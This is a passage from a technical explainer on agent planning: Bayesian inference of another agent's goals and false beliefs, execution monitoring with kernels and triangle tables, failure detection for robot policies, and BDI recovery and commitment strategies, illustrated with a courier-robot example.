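| What preconditions can mention | Can actions change facts? | Can an algorithm always determine whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|---|
| facts only | yes, in ways that depend only on facts | yes |
| beliefs about facts | yes | no |
| beliefs about beliefs | no | no |
| beliefs about facts | no | no |

Bolander and colleagues left only the case in the last row open. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proved the problem unsolvable in that case for two or more agents. With one agent, it is solvable if the agent always knows what it doesn't know, but Achilleos proved it unsolvable for several logics without this principle.

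These results rule out a method that works for every problem, but many individual problems are easy. The marble story, for example, needs only two worlds. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) limits how many levels of belief the planner considers and gives an algorithm for finding plans within that limit. This should suit a robot that needs to consider whether the courier believes the door is open, but not what the courier believes about the robot's beliefs.

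### A false belief or a different goal?

Pollack's user stated his goal, and the marble story includes the fact that Sally was away. But an observer often sees only what someone does, and the same action may come from a false belief or from a goal the observer hadn't considered.

The usual approach is *inverse planning*. The observer models how an agent with given goals and beliefs would act, then uses Bayes' rule to reason from the action back to the goals and beliefs:

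P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(action | goal, belief).

In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the probability of an action depends on the cost of reaching the goal after taking it, calculated from the state the agent believes it is in. An agent with a false belief can therefore be likely to take an action that is useless in the real world.

Suppose a second robot knows that the door to room B is shut and sees the courier reach a junction. The left corridor passes a charging station and ends at the shut door. The right corridor is a longer route to room B that is always open. The courier turns left. It may be making a delivery to room B because it falsely believes the door is open, or it may be going to recharge.

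Before the turn, the observer gives probability 0.7 to a delivery and 0.3 to recharging. Whatever the courier's goal, the observer gives probability 0.4 to the courier believing the door is open and 0.6 to it believing the door is shut. The observer expects the courier to take the sensible turn 90% of the time.

| Goal | Courier believes the door is | Prior probability | Probability of turning left | Product | Probability after the turn |
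|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deliver | open | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.45 |
| deliver | shut | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.07 |
| recharge | open | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.19 |
| recharge | shut | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.29 |

The last column gives each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.564. The observer's probability that the courier has a false belief rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and its probability that the courier is making a delivery falls from 0.7 to 0.52, but the observer still can't tell which explanation is right.

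If the observer had assumed, like Allen's program, that the courier shared its beliefs, it would have used only the two rows in which the courier believes the door is shut. It would have given recharging a probability of 0.79, and would probably have concluded that a mistaken courier had a different goal.

Seeing the same turn again would help very little. Suppose a camera at the junction records a hundred left turns by a courier whose goal and belief never change. The probability of "deliver, shut" becomes negligible. In the other three rows, a left turn has probability 0.9, so the probabilities of those rows stay in the same proportion to each other, and the probability of "deliver, open" never rises above about 0.48.

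Similar limits apply when researchers try to infer an agent's *reward function*, which assigns a number to how much the agent values each outcome. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that a family of reward functions produces the same behaviour, so an observer can't choose among them without further assumptions, however much data it has. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports Abbeel and Ng's related result that an observer can learn to imitate an expert without identifying the expert's rewards.

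### Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

Many earlier programs treated any departure from the best action as random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argued that people's departures are more systematic. For example, a person may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a program that assumes his choices reflect his preferences will infer that he wants to smoke. Their program inferred an agent's preferences together with its beliefs and its susceptibility to temptation.

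In one example, someone walks to a vegetarian cafe by a long route that passes a closed noodle shop. He may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed, or he may have been avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route. If a program interpreting the walk assumes he was confident that the noodle shop was open, his route is most probable when he also likes noodles a lot. If it assumes he knew the shop was closed, the walk is not evidence about whether he likes noodles.

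Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information rated explanations about yielding to or avoiding temptation highest. In the second, participants were not told what the walker knew; 31 explained a walk that ended at a donut shop, and 40 explained the walk past the noodle shop. For each walk, the program and the participants agreed on the top three kinds of explanation, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

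In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and the vegetarian cafe once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and 54% of the participants inferred the same preference. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this result is also compatible with an even split. Still, far fewer participants would be expected to infer a preference for the cafe if people assumed that the most frequent choice was the preferred one.

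Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) modelled three other sources of error in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*. Their simulated agent sometimes confuses its goal with a similar one, plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and occasionally performs an unintended action. They compared this model with versions that lacked one kind of mistake and with an older Boltzmann model, in which the agent plans perfectly but acts with some randomness.

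In the first experiment, participants watched an agent move through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one video, the agent used a key too early and could no longer reach the red gem. Participants still recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The full model's estimates matched this judgement, but the Boltzmann model's shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. Across 16 videos and 18 participants, the full model's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the average human judgement.

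In the second experiment, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. When it built "paer", people inferred that it meant "pear", while the Boltzmann model favoured words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to reach. The full model's correlation with the judgements of 27 participants was 0.86, but simpler models did slightly better on unintended actions in both experiments and on the short-lived planning mistakes in the second. Alanqary and colleagues fitted each model's settings to the same human judgements, but the full model's advantage held across most of the settings they tried.

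People could infer the goal without being able to identify the mistake. When asked afterwards, 81% of participants in the maze experiment and 70% in the block experiment noticed that there had been a mistake, but they correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time.

The 2021 model does not cover the courier at the junction, because it assumes that the agent and the observer share a model of the environment. Its agents can plan badly or slip, but they don't have false beliefs about which doors are open. More recent systems infer beliefs. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that represents an agent's belief as probabilities for each object's possible locations, and updates its estimates of the agent's goals and beliefs as it observes more actions. Researchers used to write the model of the agent by hand for each kind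 of problem, but the system in *AutoToM* (2025) proposes and adjusts the model itself, then carries out the inference.

### What else the observer can look for

An observer can find out what the other agent was able to see. *Who Knows What* (2026) separates what happened from which events each agent could see. Suppose the second robot learns that the courier was in another wing when someone shut the door. The robot then raises its prior probability that the courier believes the door is open from 0.4 to 0.9. After the courier turns left, the robot is 96% sure that the courier has a false belief. But it puts the probability of a delivery at only 0.68, about the same as before the turn, because a courier that thinks the door is open would turn left for either goal.

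To learn the goal, the observer needs to see the courier act where the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as at the charging station. Suppose the courier drives past the station with probability 0.9 if it is making a delivery and thinks the door is open, and with probability 0.1 in each of the other three cases. One drive past the station then raises the probability of "deliver, open" from 0.45, its value in the table's last column, to 0.88, which makes it far more informative than a hundred further turns at the junction.

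The observer can also intervene by telling the courier that the door is shut. A courier that believes the message should turn round if it is making a delivery and carry on if it is going to recharge. If each response is 90% reliable, seeing the courier turn round raises the observer's probability that it is making a delivery from 0.52 to 0.91. The message also corrects the courier's false belief, if it had one. Asking the courier for its goal would be simpler still, provided that it answers truthfully.

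Testing whether a program takes other agents' beliefs into account likewise requires situations where those beliefs make a difference. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) asked language models to infer what story characters believed and propose the best plan for each character given those beliefs. Claude identified all the beliefs correctly in 455 out of 455 cases but proposed an optimal plan in only 309. A smaller model, Qwen-9B, proposed 227 optimal plans but identified all the beliefs in only 66 cases. This may be partly because the best plan in the real world was also the best plan given the character's beliefs in 466 of 485 cases. A planner that knew the real situation and ignored the characters' beliefs could therefore have scored 96%.

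## How does an agent notice that its plan has gone wrong?

In *execution monitoring*, an agent checks, while carrying out its plan, whether the world it observes still matches what the plan needs. The courier robot can compare its plan with its beliefs directly because it has both in memory, whereas a second robot watching it has to infer the courier's goal and beliefs from its movements.

The simplest monitor would make a new plan after every step. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, rejected this as too slow. Their planner, STRIPS, took between two and twelve minutes to find plans of four to seven steps. A monitor could instead compare all the robot's beliefs with the predicted state, but it would raise an alarm whenever someone moved a chair, even if that didn't affect the plan.

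PLANEX avoids both problems by checking only the facts that the rest of the plan needs. Fikes designed it for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, 1971).

### Kernels and triangle tables

A *kernel* is the set of facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to work. PLANEX computes the kernels backwards. The last one contains the facts that the goal requires. For each earlier step *a*ᵢ, with preconditions pre(*a*ᵢ) and added facts add(*a*ᵢ),

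*K*ᵢ = pre(*a*ᵢ) ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ \ add(*a*ᵢ)).

To start at step *i*, the robot needs that step's preconditions to hold, plus anything needed later that the step won't supply. The rule can ignore the facts that steps delete, because STRIPS has already checked that the plan works if nothing unexpected happens.

The courier's last kernel is "parcel in B". Putdown makes this true, so the kernel before putdown contains only putdown's preconditions, "robot in B" and "parcel held". The move achieves only the first, so "parcel held" also belongs to the kernel before the move.

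| Point in the plan | Kernel |
|---|---|
| before pickup | robot in A, parcel in A, hand empty, door open |
| before move | robot in A, parcel held, door open |
| before putdown | robot in B, parcel held |
| at the end | parcel in B |

"Door open" is missing from the last two kernels because the courier no longer needs the door once it is in room B.

Fikes and colleagues stored all of a plan's kernels in one *triangle table*. Each row lists the facts a step needs, and the columns show where those facts come from.

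| Needed for | True at the start | Added by pickup | Added by move | Added by putdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pickup | robot in A, parcel in A, hand empty | | | |
| move | robot in A, door open | | | |
| putdown | | parcel held | robot in B | |
| goal | | | | parcel in B |

The kernel before a step consists of the facts in that step's row and all the rows below it, but only in the columns for the start and the steps already done. Before the move, these are "robot in A", "door open" and "parcel held". If "parcel held" is false, a single test rules out both this kernel and the one before putdown. The table therefore saved PLANEX work, since it tested each fact by searching for a logical proof. Fikes and colleagues conjectured that their order of testing examined the fewest cells on average, but did not find a proof.

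### Three disturbances

Before each step, PLANEX tests the kernels from last to first and resumes from the latest one that holds. Suppose the courier's sensors detect each of these changes.

| Disturbance | Latest kernel that holds | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| After the pickup, someone shuts the door | none | calls STRIPS for a new plan |
| After the pickup, someone takes the parcel and puts it back in room A | before pickup | picks the parcel up again |
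| Before the pickup, a colleague carries the parcel to room B | at the end | stops |

When no kernel holds, PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, so the new plan only has to bring the robot back to some point in the old one. If the courier can open doors, a one-step plan makes the kernel before the move hold again. If the door shuts after the courier has reached room B, the kernel before putdown still holds and PLANEX continues the old plan.

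Testing the last kernel first lets the robot benefit from good luck, such as the colleague's delivery. It can also correct a mistake in the plan. If STRIPS produces a plan with a step that the next step undoes, PLANEX finds that the later kernel already holds and skips both steps.

The 1972 version could also change the details of a plan during a run, because it stored rooms and doors as variables. In one experiment, the robot was crossing a second room to reach a third when it found a box blocking the door between them. PLANEX found another way to fill in the variables and sent the robot through a fourth room instead.

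### Does the change matter to the rest of the program?

PLANEX works on a fixed sequence of steps. In *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (1998), De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski extended monitoring to programs with loops and open choices. These programs are written in Golog, a language based on the situation calculus, in which a situation is a history of actions.

An interpreter runs the program one step at a time. Trans(δ, *s*, δ′, *s*′) means that program δ can take one step in situation *s*, leading to situation *s*′ with program δ′ left to run. For example, one step of "pickup; move; putdown" from the starting situation S₀ leads to do(pickup, S₀), with "move; putdown" left.

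After each step, the monitor checks whether anything else has happened. It adds an outside event to the history in the same way as the robot's own actions. If someone shuts the door after the pickup, the new situation is do(shut door, do(pickup, S₀)), and the usual rules determine which facts now hold. The monitor then tests whether the event matters:

Relevant(δ, *s*, *s*′) ≡ ¬∃*s*″ Do(δ, *s*′, *s*″).

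Here *s* is the situation before the event and *s*′ is the situation after it. Do(δ, *s*′, *s*″) means that the remaining program δ can start in *s*′ and finish in *s*″. The event is relevant only if the program can no longer finish. The programmer puts a test of the goal at the end of the program, so a program that finishes has achieved its goal.

If the event is irrelevant, the robot continues. Otherwise, the monitor looks for the shortest sequence of actions that would make the remaining program possible again. It tries all single actions, then all pairs, and so on, and adds the sequence it finds to the start of the remaining program.

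De Giacomo and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot that builds a tower of lettered blocks spelling "rome" or "paris". There is no "p" block, so the robot starts on "rome" and chooses an "e" as the base. A person then types in disturbances.

1. Someone stacks blocks on one "m" and one "o". Another "m" and other "o" blocks are still free, so the monitor does nothing.
2. Someone covers the remaining "o" blocks. The robot can't move a covered block, so the program can no longer finish. The monitor adds one action, which moves an "r" off an "o" and onto the table.
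3. Later, someone piles three blocks on the "o" that the robot is about to use. The monitor adds three actions to clear them.

The original program contains no instructions for any of these events. However, this monitor handles good luck worse than PLANEX does. Suppose the colleague delivers the parcel before the courier has picked it up. The program "pickup; move; putdown" can't run, because the parcel is no longer in room A, so the monitor treats the delivery as a problem. If the courier can also carry things from B to A, the monitor will have it take the parcel back to A and deliver it again. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery procedure treats every relevant event as harmful, even one that achieves the goal.

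The test for relevance also requires the monitor to simulate the rest of the program. This is difficult if the program includes sensing actions, because their results aren't known in advance. A "brave" version of the interpreter chooses each step without looking ahead, but it may reach a dead end.

Neither monitor checks whether the plan is still the best one. If someone opens a shortcut to room B, the courier's kernels are unaffected, so it still takes the long way round. Fritz and McIlraith address this problem in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, and also point out that systems often replan unnecessarily after a discrepancy.

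### Checking during a step

PLANEX and the Golog monitor make their checks between steps, but the courier might drop the parcel halfway through its move. A BDI agent can detect this if its plans include *context conditions*, which must hold throughout an action.

Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time BDI Agents*, give each basic action a precondition, a context condition, an expected effect and a condition that must hold when it ends. The system checks the context conditions of all running actions in every low-level cycle. If one fails, the system aborts the plan and notifies the part of the agent that chooses goals and plans, which decides how to respond. They tested the design in a video game about collecting resources.

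The context condition for the courier's move should include "parcel held". The action table doesn't list this as a precondition, since the robot can drive with an empty hand. But the fact appears in the kernels both before and after the move, so the plan needs it to hold throughout the move. With this condition, the courier stops where it dropped the parcel instead of driving to room B before the monitor detects that "parcel held" is false.

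*FRAMES* (2026) applies a similar scheme to humanoid robots. Each skill has preconditions, a success condition and failure conditions, and a monitor periodically classifies the skill as in progress, successful or failed.

Some effects are hard to observe directly. Konečný, Stock and colleagues (2014), in *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics*, point out that a robot may not be able to see whether it is holding a mug, but can easily sense that something is stopping its gripper from closing fully. Their monitor also checks that the signal for "holding" starts before the pickup action ends and continues after it. If the signal never starts, the grasp has missed, and if it starts and then stops during the action, the mug has slipped. A designer can allow looser timing so that delays don't cause alarms, but the monitor will then detect fewer failures.

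### Changes that no sensor reports

All these monitors compare the plan with the agent's beliefs. If someone shuts the door without the robot seeing it, the kernel before the move still appears to hold, so PLANEX sends the robot to the door.

Fikes's worked example includes this kind of mistake. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box entirely, and lists a shut door as open. The robot bumps into the missing box, photographs it and adds it to the model. It then finds nothing where the first box should be, takes another picture, and learns that this box is already next to the second one, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. The plan has depended on the door being open from the start, and PLANEX's repeated tests of that condition succeed because they check only the model. The robot discovers that the door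 is shut only when it gets there. In all three cases, the programs that move the robot correct the model, and PLANEX reacts to the correction.

Later systems also relied on an outside source for their facts. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, assumed that new information reached the monitor already in logical form, which avoided the difficult problem of deriving it from sensor data. De Giacomo and colleagues assumed that the robot observes every outside event. They concede that an agent usually sees only an event's effects, for example that a sandwich is missing rather than that the dog ate it. They suggest that the robot could invent an event to explain each difference between what it senses and what it expected, but it would still have to sense the difference. A software agent has the same problem if its environment wrongly reports that a command succeeded.

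A partial remedy is to let beliefs expire. Fichtner and colleagues' robot records when it observed each fact that can change, and forgets the fact after a set period. Once "door open" has expired, the courier can no longer prove the kernel before the move, so it has a reason to look at the door. The designer has to choose a period long enough that the robot doesn't spend its time rechecking doors, but short enough that it doesn't act on old information.

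### When is it worth looking?

The courier could use its sensors to check every fact in each kernel instead of relying on its belief store. This would take ten checks over the whole plan (4 + 3 + 2 + 1). Checking only the preconditions of the next step, and the goal at the end, would take eight. Only the two extra checks, of the door before the pickup and the parcel before the move, give early warning. The Stanford robot's model contained about 160 statements, so checking all of them at every step would have taken far more work.

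Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, treats each check as a purchase of information. Checking early leaves the agent more alternatives, but the problem may clear up by itself. A traffic jam on a road that a driver will reach in several hours may not matter. Checking late costs less, but the driver may already be stuck. In the simplest case, a check is worth making if its cost is less than

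P(failure) × (value of the best alternative now − value if the agent discovers the failure later).

Suppose a delivery through the open door is worth 20 to the courier's owner. Taking a detour from the start is worth 12, and driving to a shut door before taking the detour is worth 5. If the door is shut with probability 0.1, a reliable check is worth 0.1 × (12 − 5) = 0.7. The courier should therefore make the check if doing so lowers the delivery's value by 0.5. If the probability falls to 0.05, the check is worth only 0.35, and the courier should skip it.

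An unreliable sensor can make the check worthless. With the courier's 80%-reliable door sensor, a "shut" reading still leaves a probability of 0.69 that the door is open. Driving to the door is then worth 0.69 × 20 + 0.31 × 5, or about 15.4, which is more than the 12 for the detour. The courier should therefore drive to the door whatever the sensor reads, so it gains nothing from a single check.

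Finding the best schedule of checks for a whole plan is much harder, because the value of checking now depends on whether the agent will check again later. Boutilier's exact method took 2.7 hours for one three-step plan. Treating each precondition as the only one that could fail took about six seconds, and the value of the resulting decisions was within 5% of the best possible on average and about 17% below it in the worst case. The method also needs estimates of how often each condition fails and what each alternative is worth, which a designer may not have.

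Robots can also move to get a better view. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026), a robot uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check preconditions before each action and effects after it. The robot asks about each condition in five different wordings. If the answers agree, it uses a sixth query to check that the view is good enough. If the answers disagree, or the model judges the view inadequate, the robot asks the model where to move and tries again. The courier's plan has seven preconditions and four added facts, so this method would take at least 66 queries per delivery.

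The extra checks improved results. In simulated household tasks, the robot succeeded in an average of 66.5% of runs when it checked both preconditions and effects, 53.0% when it checked only effects and 41.5% when it checked only preconditions. The simulation favoured checking effects because Oloo and colleagues made half of all grasping and cutting attempts fail. In 100 trials with a real robot, the full system had a success rate of 88%, compared with 76% for a system that did not seek better views. The two systems also differed in other ways, so better views may not explain the whole gap.

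### Missed failures and false alarms

Making a monitor more sensitive usually means that it misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot planner that treats an expected outcome as unmet when its beliefs give that outcome a probability below 50%. A monitor that stopped the robot at a 10% chance of failure would miss fewer failures but interrupt more runs that would have succeeded.

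Many recent robots have no explicit preconditions to check. They use a learned *policy*, a neural network that turns camera images into movements, and a separate monitor looks for signs that a run is going wrong. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared one such monitor, FIPER, with a timer that used no sensor data and raised an alarm when a run had lasted unusually long. The table shows the results for PushT, one of five tasks.

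| Monitor | Failed runs missed | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 1.7% | 55.9% |
| Clock | 0% | 5.9% |

The clock did well because successful runs ended as soon as the robot succeeded, while every failed run continued to the 38-step limit. In 816 new runs with another policy, Li and colleagues changed only the rule for ending a run. This raised the clock's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs) from 0.5, chance level, to 0.965.

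A clock is still a reasonable monitor. If the courier normally takes two minutes and has been gone for ten, something has probably gone wrong. But a clock raises the alarm late. When Li and colleagues gave more credit for early alarms, the clock did not significantly outperform FIPER on any of the five tasks and was clearly worse on two. However, among PushT runs still going at a quarter of the time limit, FIPER was no better than chance at telling which would fail.

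*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a system that monitors the policy's internal activity instead. MIND identifies patterns in the network that match concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper about to close". If the second is active without the first, MIND can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early, much like the courier's grasp that fell two centimetres short. It raises an alarm only when its warning score stays high for several consecutive frames, so that one noisy image doesn't stop the robot. For one policy, the score was higher for a failing case than for a successful one about 99% of the time. MIND also raised half as many false alarms as a monitor that used the network's raw activity.

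Combining monitors can catch more kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses one detector for erratic movements and another for steady movements that make no progress. If either detector can trigger an alarm, false alarms can also increase. For example, if each detector wrongly interrupts 5% of successful runs, the two together may interrupt up to 10%.

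## When a plan fails, should the agent retry, replan or give up?

When the courier robot's touch sensor reports an empty gripper, the robot can try the same action again, look for another way to deliver the parcel, or abandon the delivery. Trying again makes sense after one missed grasp but not at a locked door. If a trolley has crushed the parcel, no plan will deliver it. In most BDI languages, the programmer writes rules for these choices in advance.

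### A missed grasp in Jason

Jason is a platform for programming BDI agents in a variant of the language AgentSpeak. Bordini and Hübner (2010), in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, defined exactly what a Jason agent does when an action fails. In slightly simplified notation, the courier might have these three plans:

```
+!deliver : parcel_in_A  <- !hold; move; putdown.
+!hold    : hand_empty   <- pickup.
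-!hold    : hand_empty   <- back_off; look; !hold.
```

Each line gives the event that triggers the plan, then the condition for using it, then the steps. The event `+!hold` occurs when the robot adopts the goal of holding the parcel, and `-!hold` occurs when a plan for that goal fails. The third line is therefore a recovery plan. A run with one missed grasp goes like this:

```
+!deliver          start the delivery plan
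+!hold             start the pickup plan
pickup             suspend the intention and wait
pickup = false     the gripper has closed on nothing
-!hold             start the recovery plan
back_off, look     both return true
+!hold             start the pickup plan again
pickup = true      resume the delivery plan
move, putdown      both return true
```

When the interpreter reaches `pickup`, it passes the action to the gripper and suspends the intention until a result comes back. If the result is true, the intention resumes at the next step. If it is false, the interpreter creates the event `-!hold`, attaches the suspended intention to it, and looks for a recovery plan. It creates the same event if the robot adopts the goal but no plan's condition holds.

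If the library has no recovery plan for a goal, the interpreter drops the whole intention, including the delivery. A programmer who doesn't want the robot to try again can leave out the recovery plan. If there are recovery plans but none of their conditions currently holds, the interpreter keeps the event for later. A failure inside a recovery plan doesn't trigger another recovery, so if `back_off` fails, the robot abandons the delivery.

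Bordini and Hübner compare recovery with backtracking in logic programming, where a program abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. A robot has already acted on the world by the time its plan fails, so it may need to undo something first. This is why the courier's recovery plan backs off and looks before trying again.

The robot can still mistake a failure for a success. If the gripper returns true whenever its motor stops, the interpreter never creates a failure event. The recovery plan can also cause trouble. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014) explain in *Multiagent Systems* that when the recovery plan finishes, the intention continues as if the robot had achieved the goal. If the plan only reported the missed grasp to the dispatcher, the robot would then drive to room B with an empty gripper.

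The recovery plan above also sets no limit on the number of attempts. Suppose a healthy arm misses 30% of the time, a badly calibrated arm always misses, and the robot initially assigns a 5% probability to bad calibration. After one miss, that probability rises to 15%, and another attempt has a 60% chance of working. After three misses, it is 66%, and the chance that a fourth attempt works has fallen to 24%. The programmer can have the robot count its attempts and stop after three.

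Jason also has commands for ending a goal before its plan finishes. If a colleague delivers the parcel, `.succeed_goal` removes the rest of the delivery as though the plan had succeeded. If a trolley crushes the parcel, `.fail_goal` makes the plan fail and triggers any recovery plan. If the dispatcher cancels the delivery, `.drop_intention` removes the intention without creating a failure event. The programmer must write the plans that detect each situation and issue the right command.

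### Goals that outlive their plans

In the Jason program above, the goal `!deliver` ends when its plan ends, whether or not the parcel has arrived. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, designed a language called CANPLAN2 that lets the programmer state the goal as a condition:

Goal(φₛ, !*e*, φ_f).

Here φₛ is the condition for success, !*e* is the event that triggers plans for the goal, and φ_f is the condition for giving up. The courier's goal could be

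Goal(parcel in B, !deliver, parcel destroyed ∨ delivery cancelled).

Suppose the library has one delivery plan for the left corridor and another for the right. The interpreter starts one and keeps the other in reserve. If someone blocks the left corridor, the robot switches to the right one. If both are blocked, it waits, because the obstruction may be temporary. If a plan runs to the end and the robot still doesn't believe the parcel is in B, the interpreter starts again with the full set of plans.

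In every cycle, a CANPLAN2 agent executes one step of an intention, takes in new events and sensor readings, and then tests the success and failure conditions of all its active goals to see whether any has been achieved or become impossible. If a colleague has delivered the parcel and the robot's sensors report this, the delivery goal ends in that cycle. Sardina and Padgham proved that if an agent starts without any goals it believes achieved or impossible, it never has such a goal at the end of a cycle.

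The order of these operations matters because CANPLAN2 adds an action's predicted effects to the agent's beliefs as soon as the agent acts. Suppose the courier again opens its empty gripper in room B and records a delivery. If its camera shows in the same cycle that the parcel isn't there, the interpreter deletes "parcel in B" before testing the goal, and the courier keeps the goal. Otherwise, the courier drops it.

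An agent also needs to know which goals are only means to others. In Sardina and Padgham's example, an agent wants to quench her thirst and goes to a shop for a can of soda. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent might give up on quenching her thirst, and an agent in one of CANPLAN2's predecessors might wait indefinitely for more soda. A CANPLAN2 agent drops the goal of buying soda and buys water, because she can't make progress on that goal and has another way to quench her thirst.

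This strategy is close to the single-minded commitment that Rao and Georgeff described, but it lets an agent drop a subgoal that is still possible. Its weakness is that it relies on the conditions attached to plans. If a plan's condition always holds but the plan never works, the agent can restart it forever. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this and assume that when a plan's condition holds, there is good reason to expect the plan to work.

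### Bold and cautious agents

An agent may also have reason to change its plan when nothing has failed, such as when a shorter route opens or a more urgent request arrives. But reconsidering takes time, and the agent may conclude that its original plan was best.

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated world for studying this problem. A robot on a grid pushes tiles into holes while the world changes unpredictably. The experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for deliberating would depend largely on the world.

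In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this with a simpler version without tiles. Holes appeared and disappeared, and the robot scored points by reaching one before it vanished. A *bold* robot carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the robot and how long planning took. They measured effectiveness as the robot's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

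The robots became less effective as their world changed faster. Bold robots did better when change was slow, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When change was rapid, cautious robots tended to do better, because they could abandon a hole that had vanished and head for a new one. When planning was slow, cautious robots lost more time to it, because they planned more often.

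A small calculation shows why neither extreme is always best. Suppose each step takes one second and reconsidering takes *c* seconds. After each step, there is a probability *q* that the world changes and makes further steps useless until the robot reconsiders. If the robot reconsiders every *k* steps, the *j*th step after a review is useful with probability (1 − *q*)^(*j*−1). Adding these up and dividing by the time taken gives the robot's rate of useful steps per second:

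(1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*) / (*q*(*k* + *c*)).

The table gives this rate as a percentage for a robot with 20-step plans.

| World | Time to reconsider | Reconsiders after every step | Every 5 steps | Only after all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow (*q* = 0.01) | 2 s | 33% | 70% | 83% |
| fast (*q* = 0.2) | 2 s | 33% | 48% | 22% |
| slow (*q* = 0.01) | 0.1 s | 91% | 96% | 91% |
| fast (*q* = 0.2) | 0.1 s | 91% | 66% | 25% |

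A bold agent, which never reconsiders its plan, does best when the world changes slowly and planning is slow, but it will eventually be following a useless plan. A cautious agent reconsiders after every step. It does best when the world changes quickly and planning is quick, but it spends the same share of its time deliberating however little the world changes. When the world changes slowly and planning is quick, or the world changes quickly and planning is slow, reconsidering every five steps works better than either strategy.

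A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't choose the best value of *k* in advance. Later researchers therefore had agents decide during a run whether to deliberate or act. Ideally, an agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions, but it can't know this without deliberating, so it has to estimate. Suppose the courier learns that a new corridor has opened. If there is a 20% chance that replanning would save 30 seconds, the expected saving is 6 seconds, so the courier should replan if doing so takes only 2 seconds.

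These estimates also take time and need information about the particular task. The philosopher Cariani objects that earlier principles for reconsidering intentions, when detailed enough to use, are either too specific to one task or too hard to compute.

### Repairing a plan before it fails

Waiting for a failure before replanning can be risky if the failure would do lasting damage. White, Tate and Rovatsos, in *Improving Plan Execution Robustness through Capability Aware Maintenance of Plans*, give the example of a truck whose route includes a road that has just flooded. If the truck carries on until it gets stuck, it may be unable to follow any recovery plan. It would do better to look for another route as soon as it learns of the flood.

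The CAMP-BDI system stores a description of each of the agent's capabilities. Each description includes an activity's preconditions and effects, and a *confidence* function that uses the agent's beliefs to estimate how likely the activity is to succeed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Preconditions can't list everything that might go wrong without making the activity almost impossible to use. For example, a slippery road doesn't violate the preconditions for driving, but it lowers the confidence.

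Before executing a step, the agent simulates its plan from its current beliefs and looks for activities whose preconditions will fail or whose confidence is below a set threshold. It sorts these by priority, then by how soon they are due, and tries to repair one.

- If a precondition will fail and the agent wants to keep the activity, it plans extra steps to restore the precondition. It might send a bulldozer to clear a blocked road before the truck arrives.
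- If that doesn't work, or if confidence is too low, the agent looks for a replacement with the same effects, such as another route.
- If it can't find a replacement, it replans a larger part of the task, and eventually the whole task.

The agent stops after one successful repair, because changing the plan may remove other problems or create new ones. It usually accepts a repair only if its confidence is above the threshold. But if the threatened activity is the next one, the agent accepts any plan to restore the precondition if that plan improves its confidence, since the alternative is certain failure.

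The designer also has to decide how to combine the confidence values of a plan's activities. One option in CAMP-BDI is to use the lowest value. This gives a plan with three activities at 0.6 the same confidence as a plan with one activity at 0.6 and two that always work. If the values are accurate probabilities and the failures are independent, the first plan succeeds 22% of the time and the second 60%. Another option is a weighted average, which can give more weight to activities that are due soon, but the average can be high even when one activity is very risky.

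White and colleagues compared CAMP-BDI with agents that replanned only after a failure, and with agents that had no way to recover. Trucks had to deliver cargo while landslips, floods and other dangers appeared. A failure could damage the truck, destroy the cargo or spill it on the road, and the experimenters varied the probability of each outcome. Each system attempted 100 deliveries in each of ten runs.

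| Measure | Probability of harm after a failure | CAMP-BDI | Replanning after failure | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
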